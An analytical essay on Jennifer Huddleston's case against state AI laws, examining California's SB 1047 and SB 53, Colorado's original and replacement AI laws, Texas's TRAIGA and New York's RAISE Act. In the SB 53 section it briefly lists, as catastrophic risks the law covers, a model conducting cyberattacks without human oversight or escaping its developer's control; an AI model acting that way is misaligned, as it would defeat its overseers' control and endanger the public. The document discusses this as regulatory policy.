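# Jennifer Huddleston on State AI Laws after SB 1047: Colorado, Texas, New York and California

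## Huddleston's argument against state-by-state AI regulation

Most U.S. law written specifically for artificial intelligence comes from the states. Congress has debated broad AI statutes but has not passed one. Forty-one states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, according to a New York University count cited in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). President Trump signed an order against such laws in December 2025. Six months later, states were regulating more, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Critics call the result a patchwork of differing state laws on the same technology, all of which a company selling nationwide must follow.

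Jennifer Huddleston, one of those critics, is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. She works on emerging technology and law, including AI, online speech, antitrust and data privacy. She is also an adjunct professor at George Mason University's law school, according to Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado. In July 2023 she told the news site PYMNTS (2023) that she was wary of calls to regulate AI "writ large" and wanted rules aimed at clear-cut harms.

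Huddleston made the case against state regulation most fully in two texts from 2025. The first, *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, is a September filing that answered a request from the Justice Department and the National Economic Council for examples of state laws that damage the national economy. The second is a Cato Institute post that is very probably hers. It refers back to a discussion "in June", which matches an essay she published on 12 June 2025 in favour of a moratorium, a temporary federal ban on states enforcing AI-specific laws. The post dates from between 20 November, when a draft of Trump's order leaked, and 11 December, when he signed it (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025).

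Huddleston argues that AI by nature crosses state lines, so each state's law adds a cost to products sold nationally, and small firms are the least able to pay it. She also argues that a single strict state can keep a product off the entire American market, and that statutes stay fixed as the technology changes.

### California's SB 1047

Much of this took shape around SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that never became law. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and build in the means to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and set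 up a new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. This summary comes from *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi described the core of the bill as a requirement that a company that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety plan.

California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it sorted models by size and ignored how they were used, so a large system would face stringent standards even for basic functions. He added in his veto letter, which GZERO Media quotes in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety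 bill*, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom did not object to a state acting on its own. He wrote that California would not abandon its responsibility, and he convened a working group whose report led to the bill's successor, SB 53. Huddleston did object to states acting on their own. In June 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, she wrote *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* for the magazine *Reason*. She referred there only to "a new California bill", presumably SB 1047. She predicted that compliance would be so costly that only the largest companies could keep developing AI, and that it would divert money from improving products. In her filing a year after the veto, she cited SB 1047 as evidence that California had considered regulating AI models.

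### Whether AI is interstate by nature

In the post, Huddleston calls AI "an inherently federal issue" because developing a model, supplying the computing power and serving the users all involve dealings across state borders. She would still let states regulate what their agencies buy and how their police use AI, and clarify that using AI does not excuse wrongdoing. She thinks generally applicable laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, can handle many of the harms that worry legislators, since these laws apply whether or not someone used AI.

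Huddleston needs more support for the step from "interstate" to "federal". The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, but where no federal law exists, states are free to regulate as they see fit, as her ally Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation writes in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), published by Cato. The exception is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade even when Congress has not legislated. Huddleston raises it in *Reason*, and a second Cato Institute post, on the signed order and probably also hers, welcomes a possible revival of Commerce Clause scrutiny. But courts apply the doctrine to individual laws, so it does not make AI regulation as a whole a federal matter.

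Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue on economic grounds that a national rule makes sense where economies of scale outweigh the value of local choice. They concede that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, because the up-front costs are huge, the product is much the same everywhere, and serving one more customer costs little. Mortgage-evaluation software and self-driving cars on city streets, however, fall in fields that states have long regulated.

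Huddleston and the Carnegie paper are fairly close on frontier models. They disagree over products such as a hiring tool that a vendor sells in every state and a local employer uses on a local applicant. Huddleston's reasoning would treat the tool as interstate because of its market, while under the Carnegie paper's approach the answer would depend on who has traditionally regulated hiring decisions. Her exception for intrastate matters does not settle whether states could regulate the tool, since her examples mostly concern a state's own use of AI.

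### What fifty sets of rules would cost

Huddleston argues that even state laws meant to help innovators can burden them. One example is the regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets approved firms test products under supervision with some rules suspended. One sandbox helps, but she warns that without reciprocity among the states, an innovator would have to seek approval in each.

Huddleston cites two figures from data privacy instead of estimating what state AI laws cost, and both figures need correcting. More than 19 states had passed comprehensive data privacy laws by the time of her filing.

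Huddleston writes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, projected that "the current patchwork" would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032. ITIF's figure is for a hypothetical in which all 50 states have their own privacy laws. When *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* was published in January 2022, only three states had passed comprehensive ones. The paper estimated that, with 50 laws, the costs each state's law imposed on businesses in other states would total $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. Over ten years, the total would exceed $1 trillion. ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), also ties the sum to "50 such laws".

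The method also calls for some caution. ITIF counted how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state had adopted between 2003 and 2021, giving each the same weight. It added other states' restrictions, scaled by those states' share of the consumer products, consumer finance and advertising industries. It then adjusted for how much each industry relies on software and estimated how the resulting index moved with industry earnings. The calculation leaves out any benefits of privacy to consumers, and ITIF calls its estimate a "rough cost projection". A lesser-known ITIF estimate supports Huddleston's argument better than the trillion-dollar figure does. It put the cost of California's law at $78 billion a year, including $32 billion outside California. If that is roughly right, one large state can impose substantial costs on the other forty-nine.

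Her second figure is $55 billion. She says California itself found that the cost of initial compliance with its privacy law "could exceed" this amount. The figure comes from a study for the state's Attorney General by Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. In the passage that the industry group TechNet quotes, they put the total at "approximately $55 billion", or about 1.8% of the state's output in 2018, so Huddleston's "exceed" slightly overstates their estimate.

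The $55 billion estimate also depends on a guess about how many firms the law would cover. The study's range ran from 15,643 to 570,066 businesses, according to the advertisers' association ANA in *California Estimates $55 Billion Initial Cost for State Businesses to Comply* (2019). JD Supra reports that the study assumed the law would cover either 50% or 75% of firms with revenue under $25 million. The CDP Institute, in *CCPA Compliance Could Cost $55 Billion*, called the total "probably much too high" because few small businesses hold data on more than 50,000 consumers. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, argued that the true costs were even higher and far exceeded the large benefits that the study also counted.

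Even if the $55 billion estimate is exactly right, it is the cost of one law in one state, and a federal privacy law with the same content would cost California's firms about as much. To show that a patchwork is expensive, one has to separate the cost of having rules from the cost of having different rules in different states, as ITIF at least tried to do.

The AI-specific estimates have the same flaw. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of its AI law. The Chamber then applied Colorado's requirements to the whole country and estimated a potential loss of 92,000 jobs. Because that scenario puts every state under the same rules, it measures the effect of strict rules but leaves out the effect of differences between state laws.

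Huddleston quotes her cost figure alone, but a rule's benefits also affect whether it is worthwhile. In *Reason* she attacked plans by California's privacy agency to regulate automated decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that its draft rules would bring businesses direct benefits averaging almost $19 billion a year over ten years. It estimated costs of $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of $1.08 billion a year over the decade. Business groups rejected these estimates, and a report that the state's chamber of commerce publicised in CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) accused the agency of understating costs and overstating savings.

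Fu and Phillips-Robins found in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state AI laws had not arrived. Of the states that legislated in 2024, 22 had banned AI-generated child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual imagery, 17 had dealt with political advertising, and 16 had set up bodies to study the technology. Laws like these rarely force a company to redesign a product. The late-2025 post opens with more than 1,000 bills and 160 enacted laws, but its author acknowledges that some of the laws only commission studies. Huddleston's argument has since become somewhat stronger. California, New York and Illinois now all have laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and more states regulating the same developers means more room for conflict.

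Some opponents dismiss the argument as lobbying. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) describes the patchwork as a narrative that AI companies and their investors have peddled for years. That may be true, but it doesn't affect the cost of compliance. A document on the New York State Senate's website argues that the costs are modest, that trillion-dollar companies can easily absorb them, and that the people who want state laws overridden don't bother to estimate them.

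### Small firms and size thresholds

Huddleston is concerned about small businesses, not trillion-dollar companies. Her example is a small business with a website, which must follow the privacy law of any state where enough of its customers live. She puts the cost in the tens of thousands of dollars. Levine argues that complicated audit and assessment rules for AI weigh less on large firms than on start-ups, because large firms already employ lawyers and compliance staff. They also have the lobbyists to shape those rules. He points to Europe's data protection regulation as a law that hurt new entrants and helped incumbents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) concedes that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would in principle spare start-ups and smaller firms high compliance costs.

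Legislators could answer this argument by exempting small firms. Wiener defended SB 1047 by saying that it applied only to "well-resourced developers", as MultiState reports in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Privacy laws have thresholds too, and the ITIF study that Huddleston relies on lists them. California's law originally covered businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, held data on more than 50,000 residents, or made most of their income from selling data. Virginia's generally applies to businesses with data on at least 100,000 consumers. Many small businesses with a website fall below all of these thresholds. Huddleston writes that the data must come from "enough consumers", but she doesn't consider in either text whether thresholds solve the problem.

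Exemptions based on size solve only part of the problem. A start-up that builds its product on another company's large model can still be affected by a rule on that model if the developer raises its price or withdraws it. Such exemptions are also open to Newsom's objection that a small model may be the dangerous one. However, a ten-year ban on state AI laws could also severely disadvantage small and mid-sized businesses, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025).

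### One state's rule and the national market

Huddleston objects most strongly to model-level regulation, meaning rules on how a developer builds or releases a model rather than on a particular use of it. The post warns that companies might withhold a product from the entire country "to avoid running afoul of a single state's law". In *Reason*, she also argued that California ends up making national policy because many companies find it easier to follow its rules everywhere than to juggle several standards. She calls this the Sacramento Effect, after the "Brussels Effect" by which European rules spread abroad.

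The concern that California could set a national standard is in tension with the argument about cost. If every company follows California's law, companies face one standard in practice and do not have to pay to comply with fifty. It is still fair to object to California writing that standard, since Texans cannot vote for its legislators. Huddleston seems to see the difference, as she writes in *Reason* that a patchwork is perhaps the "best-case scenario". Still, a single law cannot fully impose both a national standard and the costs of a patchwork.

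Levine writes that the European Union's AI Act already discourages leading developers from launching products there. Developers can still sell those products in America, whereas Huddleston fears that a strict state law would make them abandon the whole national market. She argues that large language models, unlike self-driving cars, usually cannot simply be removed from one state. She gives no example of a state law that has kept a model off the national market.

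Levine also names regulation as "a key culprit" in Europe's lag behind America in technology. He notes that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology firms are American and 3 are European, and that American start-ups drew 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. Capital markets and language surely matter too. But ITIF observes that the EU wrote its data protection regulation largely to harmonise law across its member states. If regulation caused Europe's trouble, it did so under common rules, which is a reason to fear heavy regulation from the federal government as much as from California.

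Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that one strict state justifies federal action only if its rule is substantively flawed and has a real chance of becoming the national standard. Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food met both conditions. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law overriding it. They infer that Congress can act quickly when it must. Its record on AI is less reassuring, since it repeatedly failed in 2025 to pass a moratorium on state AI laws.

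### Fixed rules and state experiments

The post also criticises state model laws for placing "static requirements" on a technology that is changing rapidly. Levine calls this the pacing problem and says it affects federal and state action alike. Huddleston concedes in her filing that law is static at the federal level too, and proposes that Congress give agencies narrow, specific powers. This is a sensible argument for narrow rules, but not for preferring Congress to the states. If anything, it favours the states, which she admitted in *Reason* "can move faster than Congress". A legislature can also provide for change. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, for example, let California's Attorney General revise the definition of which developers the law covers each year.

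The best case for state regulation is that states can act quickly and that others can learn from what they try. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis described how individual states could try out new policies, and the phrase "laboratories of democracy" grew out of his opinion. Fu and Phillips-Robins show how Congress has used the results. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, other states began to consider their own rules, and in 1967 Congress overrode state standards but let California seek a waiver. By then carmakers had learned that they could manage two standards but not more. Fu and Phillips-Robins place the best time for preemption after state laws have begun to conflict and before they become entrenched. In 2024 Tennessee passed the first law protecting musicians from AI voice cloning. *AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, argues that this law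 might never have been possible under a federal freeze.

Huddleston writes in her filing that states may be laboratories, but their experiments can have "problematic consequences with significant economic impacts". Levine makes the same objection in more detail, arguing that in a connected economy one state's experiment also affects people in other states, who never voted for it. This is a real objection to some experiments, above all those on model development, but it leaves open where else Congress would get the information. Huddleston herself draws on one such experiment when she cites Colorado's decision to delay its AI law, partly over cost, as a warning to other states. Levine does propose a substitute. He suggests sandboxes and pilot programmes that would let a state see how a technology behaves before writing rules for it, and offers Utah's sandbox for legal services as a model.

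## Laws on AI in decisions about people: Colorado and Texas

Huddleston criticises Colorado's AI law more directly than any other state AI law. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to place broad restrictions on private companies that use AI, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The law, SB 24-205, addressed the danger that software used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home disfavours people of one race, sex or age. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. They postponed it instead, then replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. Texas started from a similar draft but cut it down before passing it.

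### How SB 24-205 worked

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected a person's access to, or the cost of, education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome. A ranking that a recruiter read before choosing whom to interview would count, even though a human made the choice.

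Colorado's act required developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on applicants or customers, to take reasonable care to protect the state's residents from algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected trait such as race, age or disability. "Impact" included disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Because "unlawful" tied the definition to existing discrimination law, the act mostly did not change which unequal outcomes were illegal, but it gave companies a new duty to look for them.

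Deployers had to do most of the work. Each needed a written risk management policy and had to complete an impact assessment for every high-risk system, repeating the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data and known limits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. Deployers had to tell people before a decision that AI would play a part in it. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give them the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general.

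Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for this, including summaries of the training data and an account of how they had tested for discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company that followed the act's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

### Cost, reach and the "model-level" label

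Huddleston blames the delay of Colorado's law partly on its cost. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) gives a history roughly consistent with this. Industry criticised the law, and efforts to amend it stalled in the regular session of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, but every bill to rewrite the law stalled there too. Days before the session closed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez proposed moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The delay shows that legislators took the complaints seriously and could not agree on a remedy. It is weak evidence of how much the law would have cost, because no company had yet been required to comply.

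Huddleston does not mention two provisions of the act that bear on her wider argument. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from the risk policy and the impact assessment if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on any assessment the developer had made. They still had to meet the duty of care and give the notices. Companies could also reuse an assessment completed under another law if it was reasonably similar to the one Colorado required. This removed some of the duplicated work that makes a patchwork of state laws expensive.

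Her second objection is that Colorado's law reached beyond Colorado. The late-2025 Cato Institute post uses Colorado as its example of model-level regulation, as opposed to laws on "specific applications like the use of AI in hiring". But Colorado's law covered hiring, among other uses. Its heavier duties began only when someone used a system in a consequential decision, and it set no conditions on training a model, whereas SB 1047 would have. It exempted most research and testing before a product reached the market. It also exempted general chatbots whose terms of use forbade discriminatory content, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

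The label has some basis, since the act did bind developers. A vendor that had to describe how it checked its training data for bias would have had a reason to check it. Vendors usually sell one version of a product nationally, so a system retrained to satisfy Colorado would probably have changed for customers in other states too. But the developer's duty of care covered only the intended and contracted uses of a high-risk system, and a hiring-software vendor that disliked the rules could have stopped selling to Colorado employers. Huddleston's fear of a nationwide withdrawal fits a law on frontier models much better than it fits this one.

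### Whether existing discrimination law is enough

Huddleston's most serious objection is that generally applicable law made Colorado's act unnecessary. In many of the harms people discuss, she argues, "the issue is not the technology but the bad actor using the technology". She says legislators should first ask whether a problem is new, and clarify or update an old law if it leaves a gap. Her argument has considerable merit. An employer that rejects applicants because they are women breaks the same law whether it uses software or paper files, and a rule for software alone could make decisions made without software seem safer than they are.

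Defenders of Colorado's law reply that discrimination law mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed and complains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that impact assessments place "a proactive duty" on companies to find and fix problems instead of waiting for someone to come forward. The problem is largely a lack of information. A rejected applicant doesn't see the rejection rates for men and women, and without a notice she may not know that software ranked her. The employer can compare the rates but has little reason to look for evidence that could be used against it in court.

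This reply is strongest when neither the vendor nor the employer intends to discriminate. A system trained on past hires can learn to favour people without career breaks, and so reject more women. Existing law can address such a case only if it covers disparate impact and someone gathers the evidence. But the defenders have not shown that assessments work. Companies would have assessed themselves, and because the act never took effect, nobody knows how many would have found discrimination and how many would only have produced paperwork.

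EFF criticized the act for not letting individuals sue, arguing that no agency has the resources to pursue every violation. It noted that people in Illinois and Texas have similar biometric privacy rights on paper, but those in Illinois enjoy them far more because they can sue. It also feared that the presumption of reasonable care would make it harder for people to prove discrimination. That fear looks misplaced, since the act applied the presumption only in cases brought by the attorney general. Like Huddleston, though, EFF regards vigorous enforcement of civil rights law as one of the biggest solutions.

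Connecticut has since taken a middle course. Its 2026 law bars employers from using automation as a defence to a discrimination claim and lets courts treat voluntary bias testing as a mitigating factor, according to Arnold & Porter. This gives companies a reason to look for discrimination without requiring them to file assessments.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

After the special session, Polis convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a new law. President Trump's December 2025 order criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged SB 24-205 in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened in the case. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce SB 24-205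 that summer.

On 27 April the court blocked enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls this a temporary restraining order, while Arnold & Porter calls it a stay and says it did not address the merits. Enforcement stopped because the working group's bill would probably replace the law. So no court has accepted the constitutional case against SB 24-205, and Huddleston's suggestion that such laws raise serious interstate commerce concerns remains untested here.

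Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk policies and impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the rules apply to automated technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, for instance by scoring or ranking people. This covers some conventional scoring software that the old definition of AI might have missed. Decisions about legal services are no longer covered.

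Deployers must give notice before they use such technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must explain in plain language what part it played. The person affected can then ask how to obtain and correct personal data, and can have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must still document a product's intended uses, training data and known limits. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually allow 60 days to fix it. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work and assumed it would take less than half a full-time post, which supports EFF's concern about resources.

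The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. He published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a published estimate of compliance costs, which the state had not produced. Technology and banking groups also objected to the tight timetable and to possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger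 rules.

xAI's lawsuit was still open in early October, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) had warned in May that the case might delay the new law as well. On 20 November, however, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the date by which companies must comply.

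Colorado's decision to replace SB 24-205 gives some support to Huddleston's objection about costs. Even Rodriguez, who sponsored the original law, sponsored a replacement without its most laborious duties. Virginia's governor had also vetoed that state's AI bill as "burdensome" in March 2025. But no company ever had to carry out an impact assessment under SB 24-205 or decide whether to leave Colorado because of it, so the repeal is weak evidence about actual costs or whether companies would withdraw products from the national market.

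The repeal also complicates her case for a federal ban on such laws, because Colorado changed its own law before anyone had to comply with it. It is hard to say how far Colorado would have changed the law without the lawsuit and the federal order.

Colorado moved towards Huddleston's position on the need for AI-specific rules. SB 26-189 leaves discrimination to existing law and adds that using automated technology does not excuse a violation, which is the kind of clarification her post recommends. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law might override even this new version, partly because liability under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law could push developers to change their models' outputs. If the commission is right, Huddleston cannot simply rely on general state laws to deal with discriminatory AI, because federal law might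 displace them too.

### How Texas narrowed its law

Texas also scaled back its law before passing it. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first draft, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709), closely resembled Colorado's law. It would have required developers, distributors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect against algorithmic discrimination, and it would have mandated annual impact assessments. It was stricter than Colorado's law in some respects, such as requiring deployers to stop using a system immediately if they had reason to think it broke the rules. It was milder in others, since it exempted small businesses altogether and counted an AI output as a substantial factor in a decision only if it weighed more than any other factor.

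On 14 March 2025 Capriglione introduced a much lighter bill, HB 149, which Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two-Step* describes as a "soft-touch" approach. The House passed it 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In his signing message he told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress forbade enforcement. The law, usually called TRAIGA, took effect on 1 January 2026.

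As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) mainly prohibits a short list of uses. Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or for the sole purpose of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and they face limits on identifying people from biometric data. Government agencies and health care providers must disclose their use of AI in some settings. Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* notes that most of the compliance burden falls on government.

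For private employers, the important clause bans AI developed or deployed "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" and adds that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove intent. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) points out that employers no longer face the impact assessments in the first draft. The attorney general can still ask for much of the same information, such as the training data, performance measures and known limits, but only after a complaint. Companies then have 60 days to cure a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation left uncured, and up to $200,000 for an incurable one.

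Huddleston has said almost nothing about TRAIGA itself. Her filing lists the law, HB 149, with bills from New York and California as legislation that states had "considered", though Abbott had signed it three months earlier. She includes it in a passage about AI model regulation, where it doesn't fit well.

Judging by her general principles, Huddleston would probably object to TRAIGA much less than to Colorado's first law. TRAIGA is aimed at bad actors, and she accepts that states may regulate their own use of AI. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* notes that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so she might well call TRAIGA's discrimination clause superfluous. TRAIGA also overrides AI rules made by Texas cities. Texas thus applies to its cities the logic that Huddleston wants Congress to apply to states.

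The act also creates a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI for up to 36 months without some state licences. Applicants need approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from any agency that regulates their field, and must then report every quarter. The bans on harmful uses still apply. The late-2025 post warns that firms would need approval in every state. It does not name Texas, but the warning applies to this sandbox because the act does not provide for recognising approvals from elsewhere.

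But the warning is rather weak as a complaint about burdens, because joining a sandbox is voluntary and a company that stays out is no worse off than before. Fifty separate sandboxes would be clumsier than a shared one, but they would not burden companies the way fifty sets of duties would.

### One hiring tool under three laws

Suppose a vendor in Ohio sells software that ranks job applicants, and a retailer with 400 employees uses it to choose whom to interview. The software selects 30% of the men and 15% of the women because it ranks people without career breaks higher, though nobody intended this difference.

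Under SB 24-205, the retailer would have had to assess the tool before or soon after adopting it and review it every year. An honest review would have uncovered the gap. The gap alone would not have proved algorithmic discrimination, since the act covered only unlawful differences, and employers can sometimes defend a disparate impact by showing that the job requires the criterion. But the retailer would have had to consider whether the gap was discriminatory, and report to the attorney general if it found that it was. A rejected woman would have received the main reasons for the decision and a chance to appeal.

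SB 26-189 does not require the retailer to check whether its software favors men. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the software, explain the software's role to those it rejects and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. A rejected woman would learn that software ranked her, but not that it selects men at twice the rate of women. If she gathers evidence of that disparity, she can sue under existing state discrimination law. The court would divide fault between the retailer and the vendor, and the vendor would be liable only if the retailer had used the software as intended.

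In Texas the same facts would not violate TRAIGA, because no one intended to discriminate. The act does not require a private retailer to tell her about the software, and she cannot sue under it. She could complain to the attorney general, who could demand documents. Federal employment law still allows disparate-impact claims, so she may have a case if she can find the evidence. Littler reads the act as ending disparate impact as a theory of discrimination for AI, but the clause applies only "for purposes of this section", and a state cannot repeal federal law.

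Colorado's new law and TRAIGA differ greatly but do not conflict, so a vendor selling in both states could satisfy them with the same product and one set of documents. California's own rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, complicate matters. They require businesses to let people opt out, which Colorado does not, and Zweifel-Keegan calls the coverage thresholds in California and Colorado "vastly different". A national employer will have to work out which applicants are entitled to what, which is a real but modest example of the patchwork Huddleston describes.

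## Laws on frontier models: New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

Huddleston's case for a federal rule should be strongest for frontier models, which a few companies build once and sell everywhere. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier* that California and New York were the first states to pass transparency requirements for developers of these models. Illinois followed in 2026.

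Huddleston does not appear to have written about SB 53 or the RAISE Act by name. In her September 2025 filing, she cited California's vetoed SB 1047 and a different New York bill, S1169, which her note describes as creating a state AI task force. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act three months earlier. Any account of her view of the two laws is therefore an inference from her general argument.

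### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. He calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties under the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

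The duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

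Each large developer must write and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. California does not set the safety standards or approve the framework, but the company is legally required to follow it.

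Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

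The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers.

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 sorted models by size. SB 53 still does, but it places much lighter requirements on developers whose models exceed the threshold. They do not have to build in a way to shut the model down, hire an auditor or withhold a model that the state might consider too dangerous. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office said the law would protect the public and help the industry grow.

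### How New York moved towards California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. It passed the state Senate almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. That version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish a safety plan, hold back unreasonably risky models and disclose serious incidents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #57*. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

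The ban on releasing risky models was the most important difference from SB 53. A developer would have had to judge whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court. A cautious company might have delayed a model's release everywhere to avoid a court challenge in one state. Huddleston's warning that a single state could keep a product off the national market fits this version of RAISE better than anything Colorado or Texas passed.

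But this version never took effect. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards. MultiState (2025) suggested in October 2025 that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring RAISE closer to SB 53, which would help counter the criticism that states were creating a patchwork of laws. Hochul agreed on changes with legislative leaders and signed the June text in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The changes became law in March 2026 as a separate act, so Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists two New York laws on the subject.

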